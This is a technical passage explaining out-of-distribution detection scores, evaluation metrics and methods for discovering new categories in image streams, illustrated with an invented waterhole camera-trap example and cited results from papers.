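$$\log s_{\text{soft}}(x) = s_{\text{raw}}(x) - s_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

Liu and colleagues use this equation to explain the weakness of softmax. Both terms on the right tend to be high for known pictures, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the evidence.

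Three invented pictures from the waterhole show how the scores can conflict. One shows a zebra beside a buffalo, one an elephant in fog, and one the aardvark.

| Picture | Zebra, buffalo, elephant, lion scores | Highest softmax probability | Largest raw score | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and buffalo together (known) | 8, 8, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 8 | 8.69 |
| Elephant in fog (known) | 4, 5, 5, 5 | 0.30 | 5 | 6.21 |
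| Aardvark (novel) | 0, 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 6 | 6.01 |

Softmax ranks the aardvark as the most familiar of the three, because one of its scores is much higher than the others. The largest raw score puts it in the middle, and only energy puts it last. A different invented example would have favoured softmax. If the picture with scores of 4, 5, 5 and 5 showed a kudu, an antelope that shares features with several known species, and the one with scores of 0, 6, 1 and 0 showed a buffalo calf, energy would rank the kudu as more familiar than the calf, while softmax would rank the kudu last.

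On real data the energy score usually did better than the softmax score. Liu and colleagues describe a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A known picture and a house number from another dataset had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six datasets of novel pictures, with thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of known pictures, softmax accepted 51 per cent of the novel ones on average and energy accepted 33 per cent. On pictures of textures, however, softmax ranked known above novel slightly more often than energy did.

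Liu and colleagues also argue that energy follows the probability density of the data, because training lowers the energy of known pictures. This argument is loose because the training loss does not fix the overall level of the scores, which energy measures. The loss depends on the scores only through softmax, which ignores that level. The level is informative in practice, but it depends on the network and its training.

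### Scores from distances

Distance scores compare a picture with stored summaries of the known classes. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far it lies from each class mean in units of the usual spread:

$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x) = -\min_k\, (\phi(x) - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_k)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how features vary together. Most detectors estimate one $\Sigma$ from all classes. Suppose there are two features, and buffalo pictures have mean (4, 3), with variance 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. A picture at (8, 3) is 4 away from the mean in ordinary distance, and its squared Mahalanobis distance is 16/4 = 4. A picture at (4, 5) is only 2 away, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4/0.25 = 16. The second picture counts as much stranger because buffalo pictures vary so little in the second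 feature.

A common variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training pictures, so features that vary for every animal count for less. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compared the two forms across many pretrained image models, with ImageNet as the known data. The relative form was better in most settings, and it helped most with models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet.

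Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length. With one prototype $\mu_k$ per class,

$$s_{\text{cos}}(x) = \max_k \frac{\phi(x) \cdot \mu_k}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert\, \lVert \mu_k \rVert}$$

A picture at (8, 6) points in the same direction as the buffalo mean at (4, 3), so its cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible value. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 40, far more than for either of the other two pictures. Bendale and Boult point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that cosine distance therefore does not limit open space. Scaling every feature list to the same length removes this problem, but then the detector can no longer use the length as evidence.

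### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult proposed in the same paper, gives the classifier an explicit "unknown" output. It treats an input's list of raw class scores as a point, and the average list for each class as that class's reference point. For example, a picture of a hammerhead shark should score high for hammerhead, fairly high for other sharks and whales, and low for baseballs.

OpenMax prepares for unfamiliar pictures using only pictures of known classes. For each class, it averages the score lists of the training pictures that the network classified correctly, and measures how far each picture's list lies from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the paper's experiments). The fitted curve $F_k(d)$ estimates the probability that a picture at distance $d$ is an outlier for class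 $k$.

For a new picture, OpenMax takes the $\alpha$ highest-scoring classes and reduces each score according to its outlier probability. If class $k$ has rank $i$ and the picture lies at distance $d_k$ from its average,

$$\omega_k = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, F_k(d_k), \qquad \hat z_k = \omega_k z_k, \qquad \hat z_0 = \sum_k (1-\omega_k)\, z_k$$

(The paper's printed algorithm has $1 - F_k$ where its explanation calls for $F_k$; the formula here follows the explanation.) OpenMax assigns the score removed from the known classes to the unknown class, numbered 0, then applies a softmax to all the revised scores to get the final probabilities. It rejects the picture if the highest probability belongs to the unknown class or is too low.

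The aardvark's scores were 0, 6, 1 and 0. If $\alpha = 4$ and the aardvark is far enough from the buffalo and elephant averages that $F$ is 0.9 for both, buffalo's score drops from 6 to 1.95 and elephant's from 1 to 0.55. The unknown class receives the 4.5 removed from them, which gives it a probability of about 89 per cent. Plain softmax gave buffalo 99 per cent.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images, of which 50,000 came from known ImageNet classes, 15,000 came from unknown classes, and 15,000 were artificial ones built to fool a network. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax did with its best threshold. Most of the failures they describe involve unknown classes close to known ones. A different kind of shark produces nearly the same pattern of scores as a hammerhead, so its distance from the hammerhead average gives little reason to reject it.

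### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold without any novel data, an engineer scores a set of pictures of known categories that the network did not train on and picks the value that accepts most of them. With 1,000 such pictures and a target of 95 per cent, the threshold is the 50th-lowest score. Liu and colleagues set theirs this way. About one in twenty later pictures of known categories will then fall below the threshold, as long as they resemble the ones the engineer used, which they would not during a foggy week, for example.

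This procedure determines how many zebras the camera rejects but not how many aardvarks it catches. The 95 per cent figure is also a convention. The best cut-off depends on how common novel inputs are, which Fang and colleagues showed cannot be estimated from known data.

Many detectors with this kind of threshold still receive information about novel data in other ways. OpenMax's calibration needs no threshold, but the method has three other settings: the number of large distances, $\alpha$, and the lowest acceptable probability. Bendale and Boult suggest choosing them on training pictures plus a sample of unknown ones. Liu and colleagues also offer a version of their method that trains the network to give high energy to outliers, using a huge collection of web pictures with the known classes removed. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of novel pictures wrongly accepted as known from 33 per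 cent to 3 per cent. A detector can therefore benefit greatly from novel examples, even when they differ from the ones it will meet later.

The rejection threshold is also only one of the cut-offs an open-world system needs, because opening a new category calls for another.

### Judging a detector

AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random novel picture as less familiar than a random known one, and it needs no threshold. Of the three invented pictures, the aardvark is novel, so it forms one pair with the picture of the zebra and buffalo and another with the foggy elephant. Softmax gets both pairs wrong, so its AUROC is 0. The largest raw score gets one pair right, for an AUROC of 0.5, and energy gets both right, for an AUROC of 1.

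The other common measure is the false-positive rate at 95 per cent recall, or FPR95, where "positive" means known. It is the share of novel pictures that the system accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of known pictures, so lower is better. The CIFAR-10 comparison above, 51 per cent for softmax and 33 per cent for energy, used this measure.

Neither number depends on how common novel inputs are, which matters a great deal for a deployed system. Suppose the camera takes 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show a novel species. A detector that flags 90 per cent of the novel pictures and 5 per cent of the known ones has an FPR95 of 10 per cent.

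- It flags 90 of the 100 novel pictures.
- It flags 495 of the 9,900 known pictures.
- Of 585 flags, 90 are right, which is about 15 per cent.

More than five in six pictures in the warden's folder of possible discoveries therefore show zebras, buffalo, elephants or lions. If half of the 10,000 pictures were novel, 95 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. At the original rate of novel pictures, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in a hundred known pictures, while still catching 90 of the novel ones, for even half of its flags to be correct.

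Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. They recommended also reporting the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes into account how common each group is. Researchers often avoid the issue by testing on equal numbers of known and novel inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier benchmark for this choice, which they consider unrealistic.

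### Near and far unknowns

Detection is much harder when the novel class resembles a known one. Papers call such inputs "near" and clearly different ones "far". In OpenOOD, the standard benchmark, a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, has to reject both far unknowns, such as handwritten digits and house numbers, and near ones, such as photographs from CIFAR-10. In *Continual Novelty Detection*, Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021) object to tests that draw novel pictures from a very different dataset, since a detector can succeed by picking up other differences between the datasets without recognising a new kind of object. Unknown animals at the waterhole are mostly near, because the same camera photographs every animal against the same background.

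*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector that uses a model trained on captioned pictures. The detector compares each picture with the names of the known classes and with other texts that represent everything else.

| Known classes | Novel pictures | Kind | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO, objects outside ImageNet's classes | Near | 0.84 | 61% |
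| ImageNet | OpenImage-O, varied photographs | Far | 0.94 | 32% |
| ImageNet | Textures | Far | 0.97 | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.84 | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | Far | 1.00 | 0.01% |

At an FPR95 of 61 per cent, the detector in the base-rate example would flag only 39 of the 100 novel pictures. It would also flag the same 495 known ones, so about 7 per cent of its flags would be correct.

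Better features can narrow the gap. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) used DINOv3-L, a large image model pretrained without labels, and left its weights unchanged. With only unlabelled pictures of the known classes, its detector reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the near case of CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, roughly matching models fine-tuned with labels. However, CIFAR-10 consists of common things such as ships, horses and cats. DINOv3-L was pretrained on a vast collection of images, so it had almost certainly processed many pictures of these classes, even though they were new to the detector. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 3.1 million images, similarly cautions that pretrained networks improved detection in its own tests partly because some of the "unknown" pictures came from ImageNet, on which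 the networks had trained. It also found that larger or newer networks did not automatically detect better, and that error rates remained too high for practical use.

*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) offers an explanation for the remaining gap. Its method adds a measure of how a picture's representation changes from layer to layer, which improved every detector about 2 to 6 times as much on far unknowns as on near ones. Far unknowns take an unusual path through the network, while a near unknown often ends up confidently in a plausible known class after following much the same path as that class's pictures. If the network processes an aardvark almost exactly as it processes a buffalo, a new formula applied to the same features can do little to tell them apart.

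### Whether better classifiers detect better

Findings conflict on whether networks that classify known classes more accurately are also better at detecting unknown ones. Studies by Vaze and colleagues and by Galil and colleagues found that they are, which would mean that ordinary progress in classification improves detection without separate work on it. A later study by Wang and colleagues reported the opposite in large-scale tests.

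Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, argue that earlier studies varied too many things at once. They compared 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, using 21 detectors and eight sets of novel pictures. Up to the accuracy of the standard version, about 76 per cent, more accurate classifiers were better at detecting novel pictures (a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match). Above that level the correlation was −0.08. They describe this as a rise followed by a fall, although a correlation so close to zero means the trend was nearly flat on average. The fall was steep for some detectors and absent for others. Training methods that blend pictures together to raise accuracy tended to squeeze the features and scores into a narrower range, so known and novel pictures overlapped more.

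Their results also suggest why accuracy and detection moved together. The highest softmax probability separated novel pictures from correctly classified known ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified known ones with only 0.68. It therefore partly measures whether the classifier is likely to be wrong, and a more accurate classifier gives it fewer difficult known pictures to confuse with novel ones. Scores that use richer features depended less on whether the classifier was right. A detector based on the distance to the nearest training pictures scored 0.89 against correctly classified pictures and 0.84 against misclassified ones, and GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 0.90 against both.

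No detector was best for every network. The pairing of detector and training recipe explained 21 per cent of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone, while the kind of novel data explained 34 per cent. Several leading methods performed best on the standard ResNet-50, on which they had probably been developed. Krumpl and colleagues therefore recommend distance-based or statistical scores for networks with unusual training. Their study covers one older design in detail and includes only a preliminary check on newer transformer networks. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* found much the same for pretrained transformers, where a lead of more than ten percentage points in accuracy did not reliably bring better detection. Accuracy is an even weaker guide to detection when a network keeps learning new classes. Gupta and colleagues found that a method with an average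 accuracy of about 45 per cent detected novel classes better than one with about 60 per cent.

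## The decision to open a new category

A detector that compares each picture only with the known classes (zebra, buffalo, elephant and lion) rejects both the second porcupine and the first aardvark, because both are far from all four. It does not detect that only the aardvark needs a new category. If the system opened a category for every rejected picture, it would have as many porcupine categories as porcupine pictures. It therefore also has to compare each picture with the categories it has opened, some of which may contain only one picture.

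Suppose the system has $K$ categories so far, including the known classes, and category $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ pictures. In the assign-or-create decision, the system either assigns the next picture to one of these categories or opens category $K+1$ for it. The choice depends on how well the picture fits each category, and may also depend on how common each category is. If nearly every animal at the waterhole is a buffalo, an odd-looking animal is more likely to be a strange buffalo than a new species.

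### Weighing size against fit

The Chinese restaurant process puts numbers on the second consideration without fixing how many categories there will be. The name comes from a metaphor in which customers enter a restaurant one at a time and sit either at an occupied table or at an empty one. Raykov, Boukouvalas and Little (2014), in *Simple approximate MAP Inference for Dirichlet processes*, give the probabilities for the next customer:

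$$P(\text{join } k) = \frac{n_k}{\alpha + n}, \qquad P(\text{open a new one}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how readily new tables open. Large tables attract more customers, an effect known as "rich get richer".

So far the pictures themselves play no part. A Dirichlet process mixture adds them by giving every category its own distribution over features, for example a cloud of points around a mean. The density of that cloud at the new picture, $p_k(x)$, is the category's fit. A category that does not exist yet has no mean, so its fit $p_{\text{new}}(x)$ is an average over all the means it might turn out to have, weighted by a prior that somebody chose. Multiplying size by fit gives the weight of each option:

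$$\text{join } k:\ n_k\, p_k(x), \qquad \text{open a new one}:\ \alpha\, p_{\text{new}}(x)$$

Suppose the camera has stored 60 buffalo and 39 porcupine pictures, $\alpha$ is 1, and an aardvark walks in.

| Option | Size or $\alpha$ | Fit | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo | 60 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 46% |
| Porcupine | 39 | 0.0005 | 0.0195 | 15% |
| New category | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 39% |

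Buffalo has the largest weight, although a new category would explain the picture 50 times better. If the picture fitted buffalo only half as well, at 0.0005, the buffalo weight would fall to 0.03 and a new category would win with 0.05. In general, a new category beats category $k$ when

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_k(x)} > \frac{n_k}{\alpha}$$

Here a new category must explain the aardvark 60 times better than the buffalo category does, and this threshold rises with every buffalo picture. After 6,000 buffalo pictures, it would have to explain the aardvark 6,000 times better. This keeps the system from opening a category for every muddy buffalo, but it also makes a rare species hard to discover if it resembles a common one. In a feature space with hundreds of dimensions, however, one category can fit a picture better than another by a factor far larger than 6,000, and category sizes then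 matter only in close cases.

The model gives probabilities, and the system does not have to choose the largest. The usual way to fit the model, Gibbs sampling, repeatedly goes through all the pictures and reassigns each one at random according to these probabilities, so it can undo early mistakes. Raykov and colleagues replaced the random draw with the largest weight. On artificial sets of 600 points, their version needed about 13 passes on average, compared with about 2,020 for Gibbs sampling. But their version found about seven categories too few, while Gibbs sampling found about one too few, and the categories their version missed were mostly small. This may be because a system that always picks the largest weight never opens a category that is less likely than another option, such as the new category in the table, which has a 39 per cent chance, however many similar pictures arrive.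 The continual learner CN-DPM weighs size and fit in the same way to decide when to add a new neural network.

### How fast the number of categories grows

The first picture always opens a category. After $i$ pictures, the chance that the next one does so is $\alpha/(\alpha+i)$, so the expected number of categories after $n$ pictures, before anyone looks at their contents, is

$$E[K_n] = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i} \approx \alpha \ln\left(1 + \frac{n}{\alpha}\right)$$

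Replacing the sum with an integral gives the logarithm, and the error is always less than one category. With $\alpha = 1$, the sum gives about 5 categories after 100 pictures, 10 after 10,000 and 14 after a million. The number has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. With $\alpha = 10$, it is about 70 after 10,000 pictures. Choosing $\alpha$ therefore means deciding, before any categories have appeared, how often new categories should appear.

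The Pitman-Yor process, which Raykov and colleagues mention as a generalisation, lets the number of categories grow faster. It adds a discount $d$ between 0 and 1. An existing category gets weight $n_k - d$ and a new one gets $\alpha + dK$, so each new category makes another more likely. The expected number of categories then grows roughly in proportion to $n^d$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, it is about 21 after 100 pictures and 224 after 10,000. This suits streams with very many rare kinds, such as insects around a lamp. The large animals near one waterhole are a limited set, but under both priors the expected number of categories keeps growing. The fits can partly correct this, since a picture that closely matches an existing category is unlikely to open a new one.

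### From probabilities to a distance threshold

Most streaming systems use a simpler rule and open a category when a picture is too far from all existing ones. Kulis and Jordan (2012), in *Revisiting k-means*, derived this rule from the Dirichlet process mixture. They named the resulting algorithm DP-means after k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ means, recomputes the means and repeats.

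Their derivation assumes that every category is a round cloud with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in all directions, and that the means of new categories come from a broad cloud around zero with variance $v^2$. With $D$ features, the two weights are

$$\text{join } k:\ n_k\,(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-D/2} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\mu_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

$$\text{open}:\ \alpha\,\bigl(2\pi(v^2+\sigma^2)\bigr)^{-D/2} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2}{2(v^2+\sigma^2)}\right)$$

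Now let the clouds shrink, so that $\sigma^2$ goes to zero. If $\alpha$ stayed fixed, the weight for joining would vanish for any picture not exactly at a mean, and every picture would get its own category. Kulis and Jordan therefore make $\alpha$ shrink too:

$$\alpha = \left(1 + \frac{v^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{D/2} \exp\left(-\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that somebody has to choose. After this substitution both weights contain the factor $(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-D/2}$, which cancels. Taking logarithms and multiplying by $-2\sigma^2$ turns the largest weight into the smallest of these costs:

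$$\text{join } k:\ \lVert \phi(x)-\mu_k\rVert^2 - 2\sigma^2 \ln n_k, \qquad \text{open}:\ \lambda + \frac{\sigma^2}{v^2+\sigma^2}\lVert \phi(x)\rVert^2$$

As $\sigma^2$ goes to zero, the last term of each cost disappears. The picture then joins the category with the nearest mean unless the squared distance to that mean exceeds $\lambda$, in which case it opens a new category. A distance limit of 2.5 corresponds to $\lambda = 6.25$.

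DP-means passes through the data repeatedly, and Kulis and Jordan prove that no pass increases the total

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{x \in k} \lVert \phi(x)-\mu_k\rVert^2 + \lambda K$$

so $\lambda$ is the price of a category. Opening one pays off if it reduces the squared distances by more than $\lambda$.

The limit also removes the term $2\sigma^2 \ln n_k$, so category size no longer has any influence. Raykov and colleagues regard this as the main defect of DP-means. In the full model, $\alpha$ controls the rate of new categories largely independently of distances, whereas in DP-means the rate depends only on distances. It is also unclear how to choose $\lambda$ when there are many features, and a few outliers can produce many spurious categories. Raykov and colleagues compared DP-means with their own method on seven small datasets, scoring agreement with the true classes from 0 to 1. On wine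 measurements, DP-means scored 0.42 and their method 0.86, but DP-means did better on the breast cancer and vehicle datasets.

DP-means does not take the number of categories as an input, but both sets of experiments relied on knowledge of that number to set $\lambda$. Kulis and Jordan computed $\lambda$ from an approximate number of categories, and Raykov and colleagues picked the $\lambda$ that gave the true number. Neither number would be available for images from a camera at a waterhole.

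### The vigilance test

Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg built a similar test into neural networks in the 1980s. Their adaptive resonance theory limits forgetting by letting an input change a stored category only if the two match closely enough.

The simplest version, ART 1, treats an input $I$ as the set of features present in it, and stores for each category $k$ a set of features $T_k$, called the template.

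1. Rank the categories by $|I \cap T_k| / (\beta + |T_k|)$, where $\beta$ is a small constant. This favours templates that the input contains almost entirely.
2. Take the top category and check whether it accounts for enough of the input: $|I \cap T_k| / |I| \geq \rho$. The threshold $\rho$ is called the vigilance.
3. If it passes, keep only the shared features in its template. If it fails, set it aside and test the next category.
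4. If no category passes, open a new one with $I$ as its template.

In the example of the child who met a cow, the cow has five of the features listed earlier. It shares all four features of the horse template and four of the five in the dog template, so the horse ranks first. The horse template matches 4/5 of the cow's features. With a vigilance of 0.75, that is enough for the cow to join the horse category, as it did for the child. With a vigilance of 0.9, the horse template fails, the dog template fails with the same 4/5 match, and a new category is opened for the cow.

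DP-means and ART 1 both open a new category when no stored one is similar enough to the input, regardless of how many members each category has. In both, a single threshold sets how fine the categories are. ART 1's threshold, the vigilance, is the minimum share of the input's features that a template must match, so it lies between 0 and 1, whereas a sensible $\lambda$ in DP-means depends on the scale of the features. ART 1 templates can only lose features, so categories broaden with use. A high vigilance limits this, because a template that has lost most of its features no longer matches enough of a typical input.

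### Why the order of arrival matters

Suppose three pictures lie at positions 0, 2 and 4 on a line, and the distance threshold is 2.5. In sequential leader clustering, the simplest rule for a stream, the first picture of each category becomes its leader, whose position stays fixed.

- **Order 2, 0, 4.** The picture at 2 becomes a leader. The other two both lie 2 away from it and join, so there is one category.
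- **Order 0, 2, 4.** The picture at 0 becomes a leader, and the one at 2 joins it. The one at 4 is 4 away from the leader and opens a second category.

The pictures and the threshold are the same in both cases. At the waterhole, 0 and 4 might be a calf and an old bull, with a young adult in between, and the number of buffalo categories would depend on which of them was photographed first.

Replacing the leader with the running mean of its category helps only partly. In the order 2, 0, 4, the mean moves to 1 after the second picture, so the picture at 4 is 3 away and opens a category. Every order then gives two categories, but the picture at 2 ends up with 0 in some orders and with 4 in others. DP-means as Kulis and Jordan run it does better on this example because it starts with one category at the mean of all the data, which is 2, and no picture is far enough away to leave it. One category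 also scores lower on the objective that DP-means minimizes, at 14.25 against 14.5 for two. A streaming system cannot start this way because its data have not all arrived. Even with all the data, the result of DP-means generally depends on the order in which it processes the points, as Kulis and Jordan acknowledge.

The order of the pictures matters because a streaming system commits to an answer for each one before later pictures arrive. The Chinese restaurant process does not cause this dependence, because the probability it gives a grouping depends only on the sizes of the groups. If $\alpha = 1$, for example, the chance that the first two of three customers share a table and the third sits alone is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{3}$, the same as the chance that the last two share and the first sits alone.

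### An answer for every picture

*On-the-Fly Category Discovery* (Du et al., 2023) requires a model to assign each picture a category as soon as it arrives. The model first trains on labelled pictures of known classes, then receives unlabelled pictures of known and novel classes one at a time, with no second pass. Methods that discover categories in a stored batch can compare all the pictures before assigning any. A camera using the on-the-fly approach would have to label the first porcupine immediately, for example as "category 5", and ideally give every later porcupine the same label.

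The usual test datasets include CUB, with 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars, with 196 car models. Half of the classes are treated as known and the other half as novel. Half of the training pictures of each known class go into the labelled set, and the rest go into the stream with the pictures of the novel classes. On CUB this gives about 1,500 labelled pictures and a stream of about 4,500. Two thirds of the stream shows novel species, whereas one picture in a hundred from a camera trap might be novel. Accuracy is the share of stream pictures in the right category after matching each true class to at most one of the categories formed. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below use the strict version, with a single matching for the whole stream.

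### Hash codes and fragmented classes

Du and colleagues' system, SMILE, assigns pictures to categories by hash code instead of using a distance threshold. It compresses a picture's features to a short list of numbers, 12 in the standard setting, and keeps only their signs. The resulting string of pluses and minuses is the hash code, and each code corresponds to one category. If the code has occurred before, the picture joins that category. Otherwise it opens a new one. With 12 signs there are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ possible categories.

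Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Prototypical Hash Encoding for On-the-Fly Fine-Grained Category Discovery*, explain why using the signs of a picture's features as its category code splits classes. Two pictures of the same bird in different poses may have nearly identical features, but if one feature is 0.02 in the first and −0.02 in the second, the codes differ and the pictures are put in separate categories. Longer codes make this more likely. If each sign had a 5 per cent chance of flipping, independently of the others, a picture would keep its class's usual code 54 per cent of the time with 12 signs, 19 per cent with 32 and 4 per cent with 64.

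In tests on the 200 species of CUB, SMILE formed 580 categories with 12 signs, 924 with 16, 2,146 with 32 and 2,910 with 64. With 64 signs, the categories averaged fewer than two pictures each, and accuracy was 23 per cent, down from 32 per cent with 12 signs. Du and colleagues knew that hash codes are sensitive to variation within a class and designed SMILE to reduce the problem, but much of it remained, as these counts show.

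Zheng and colleagues' own system, PHE, tolerates small differences. It learns a central code for each known class and trains the network to keep these codes at least a minimum number of signs apart. A picture joins a category if its code differs from the central one in no more than about half that number of signs, and otherwise its own code becomes the centre of a new category. PHE formed 339 categories on CUB with 12 signs and 493 with 64, and its accuracy stayed between 36 and 39 per cent. The tolerance is a distance threshold again, counted in signs. (Zheng and colleagues' text computes the minimum separation from the number of known classes, although the printed formula has the symbol for all classes, including the novel ones that nobody should know about.)

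*Assignment-Driven Hash Learning in a Hyper-Semantic Space* still uses hash codes, but it finds that features lose quality when converted to codes and that known classes take up most of the space.

### TALON and prototypes that move

*TALON* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes back to using distances instead of codes. It stores one prototype per category, the average direction of its features, and compares each picture with all the prototypes by cosine similarity. If the highest similarity reaches a threshold of 0.7, or 0.75 with a different pretrained network, the picture joins that category. Otherwise, its features become the prototype of a new category. This is close to leader clustering, except that the prototypes move and the network keeps learning.

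After each batch of 64 pictures, a prototype moves towards the average $\bar{z}_j$ of the pictures that joined it:

$$\mu_j \leftarrow (1-\alpha_j)\,\mu_j + \alpha_j\,\bar{z}_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \eta \cdot \text{conf}_j \cdot \frac{n_j}{n_j + \kappa}$$

TALON then rescales $\mu_j$ to length 1. In the formula, $n_j$ is the number of pictures that joined in this batch, $\text{conf}_j$ is their average similarity to the prototype, and the constants $\eta$ and $\kappa$ are 0.06 and 32 for known classes and 0.3 and 8 for new ones. If four pictures with an average similarity of 0.8 join a category, the step is $0.3 \times 0.8 \times 4/12 = 0.08$ for a new category and about 0.005 for a known one. The new prototype moves about fifteen times as far, which makes sense because the single picture it started from may represent its class poorly. A prototype that started from an outlier hardly changes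 if no more pictures join it.

TALON also updates the network during the stream. One part of the training objective rewards confident assignments, another keeps the average features of each category close to its stored prototype, and a third aims to keep categories apart. Rewarding confidence is risky because the network has no labels for detecting confident but wrong assignments.

Wu and colleagues tested how much each part contributes, using features from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures. In the table, "margin training" means training on the known classes to pull each class together and leave more room between classes.

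| Version | Accuracy on CUB | Accuracy on Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| PHE, for comparison | 35.1% | 36.2% |
| Fixed prototypes and fixed network | 44.5% | 47.8% |
| With margin training | 45.7% | 49.0% |
| With margin training and moving prototypes | 46.7% | 52.7% |
| With margin training and an updated network | 46.7% | 52.1% |
| Full TALON | 45.5% | 53.5% |

On CUB, fixed prototypes without hash codes beat PHE by more than nine points, and the rest of TALON added one more point. The full system did slightly worse than the versions that updated only the prototypes or only the network. The updates helped more on cars. The main lesson is that a plain similarity threshold on good features outperforms hash codes that discard most of the information in those features.

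With CLIP features, TALON formed 153 categories on CUB and 299 on Stanford Cars. SMILE formed far more on both, but it used a different pretrained network, DINO. CUB has 200 species, so at least 47 had no category of their own in TALON's results. A threshold can merge classes as well as split them, and Wu and colleagues confirmed in tests that raising it produces more new categories.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Creation*, try to learn the threshold by inventing novel examples during training. Their system blends pictures of two known classes, then changes the blend slightly to make the classifier less certain and to move the blend away from the known data. It sets the threshold midway between a high percentile of the known pictures' similarities and a low percentile of the invented ones', and adjusts it gradually. Accuracy depended less on the starting value than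 it did on the value of a fixed threshold, but the reported starting value was 0.6 for some datasets and 0.7 for others, so some tuning for each dataset remained. Their comparison of category counts also lists their accuracy on CUB as 57.8 per cent beside strict figures for SMILE and PHE, but that number comes from a more lenient scoring that matches known and novel classes separately. Their strict figure is 42.5 per cent.

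### PACO's chain of decisions

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PACO*, argue that one threshold does too much if it has to separate known classes from novel ones and novel categories from each other. PACO splits the work into three steps. It scales every feature list to length 1, so similarity is again cosine similarity, and keeps the prototypes of the known classes fixed during the stream.

1. **Routing.** PACO computes the picture's similarity to every known class. If the best known class leads the second best by at least $\tau_{\text{hi}}$, the picture joins it and the process ends. If even the best similarity is below $\tau_{\text{lo}}$, only the categories opened during the stream remain candidates. In all other cases every category does.
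2. **Birth test.** If the highest similarity among the candidates reaches $\tau_{\text{birth}}$, the picture joins the best match. (The formula in the paper also subtracts the logarithm of a background density, but this is the same for every picture, so the test is a plain similarity threshold.)
3. **Attach or create.** If the picture fails the birth test, PACO compares it with the new categories only, using the score

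$$a_k = \log n_k + \kappa_k\, \mu_k \cdot u - \log p_0$$

where $u$ is the picture's feature list, $p_0$ is the constant background density, and $\kappa_k$ is larger for categories whose members lie close together. The picture joins the category with the highest score if that score reaches $\tau_{\text{create}}$. Otherwise it opens a new category.

The score in the third step resembles the Chinese restaurant process. Removing the logarithm gives the size $n_k$ multiplied by an exponential that measures fit. The second step also uses a size term to choose the best match, but PACO first adds a million to every size. A category with 1,000 pictures therefore gains only about 0.001 over a category with one, so size has no practical effect on that choice.

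In the aardvark example, with invented thresholds of 0.25 for $\tau_{\text{hi}}$, 0.1 for $\tau_{\text{lo}}$ and 0.55 for the birth test, the aardvark's similarity is 0.42 to buffalo, 0.33 to elephant and 0.40 to the porcupine category opened last week. Buffalo leads elephant by only 0.09, so all categories remain candidates. The highest similarity, 0.42, fails the birth test. If the porcupine score is also below $\tau_{\text{create}}$, the aardvark opens a new category. If the next aardvark has a similarity of 0.70 to the first, it passes the birth test and joins the new category without reaching the third step.

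### Thresholds from simulated discovery

PACO has no novel pictures for setting its thresholds, so it treats known classes as if they were novel. To set $\tau_{\text{hi}}$, it measures the best class's lead over the second best for each labelled picture, once with the true class available and once with it removed. It then picks the threshold that best separates the two sets of leads. It finds $\tau_{\text{birth}}$ in the same way from the highest similarities, then lowers it by their spread so that fewer known pictures open categories by mistake. It sets $\tau_{\text{lo}}$ one standard deviation below the lowest similarity of any labelled picture to its best class.

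PACO sets the last threshold, $\tau_{\text{create}}$, by simulating the whole task on labelled pictures, presented in random order and starting with no categories. The first picture of each class should open a new category, and later pictures of that class should join it. PACO records the attachment scores in both cases and chooses the threshold that best separates the two sets of scores.

During the real stream, only the birth threshold changes. Once at least two new categories have enough members (about four pictures each on CUB), PACO measures how tightly they cluster and may lower the threshold, but never raises it above its starting value. A lower threshold makes it easier for a picture to join an existing category, so fewer new ones open late in the stream.

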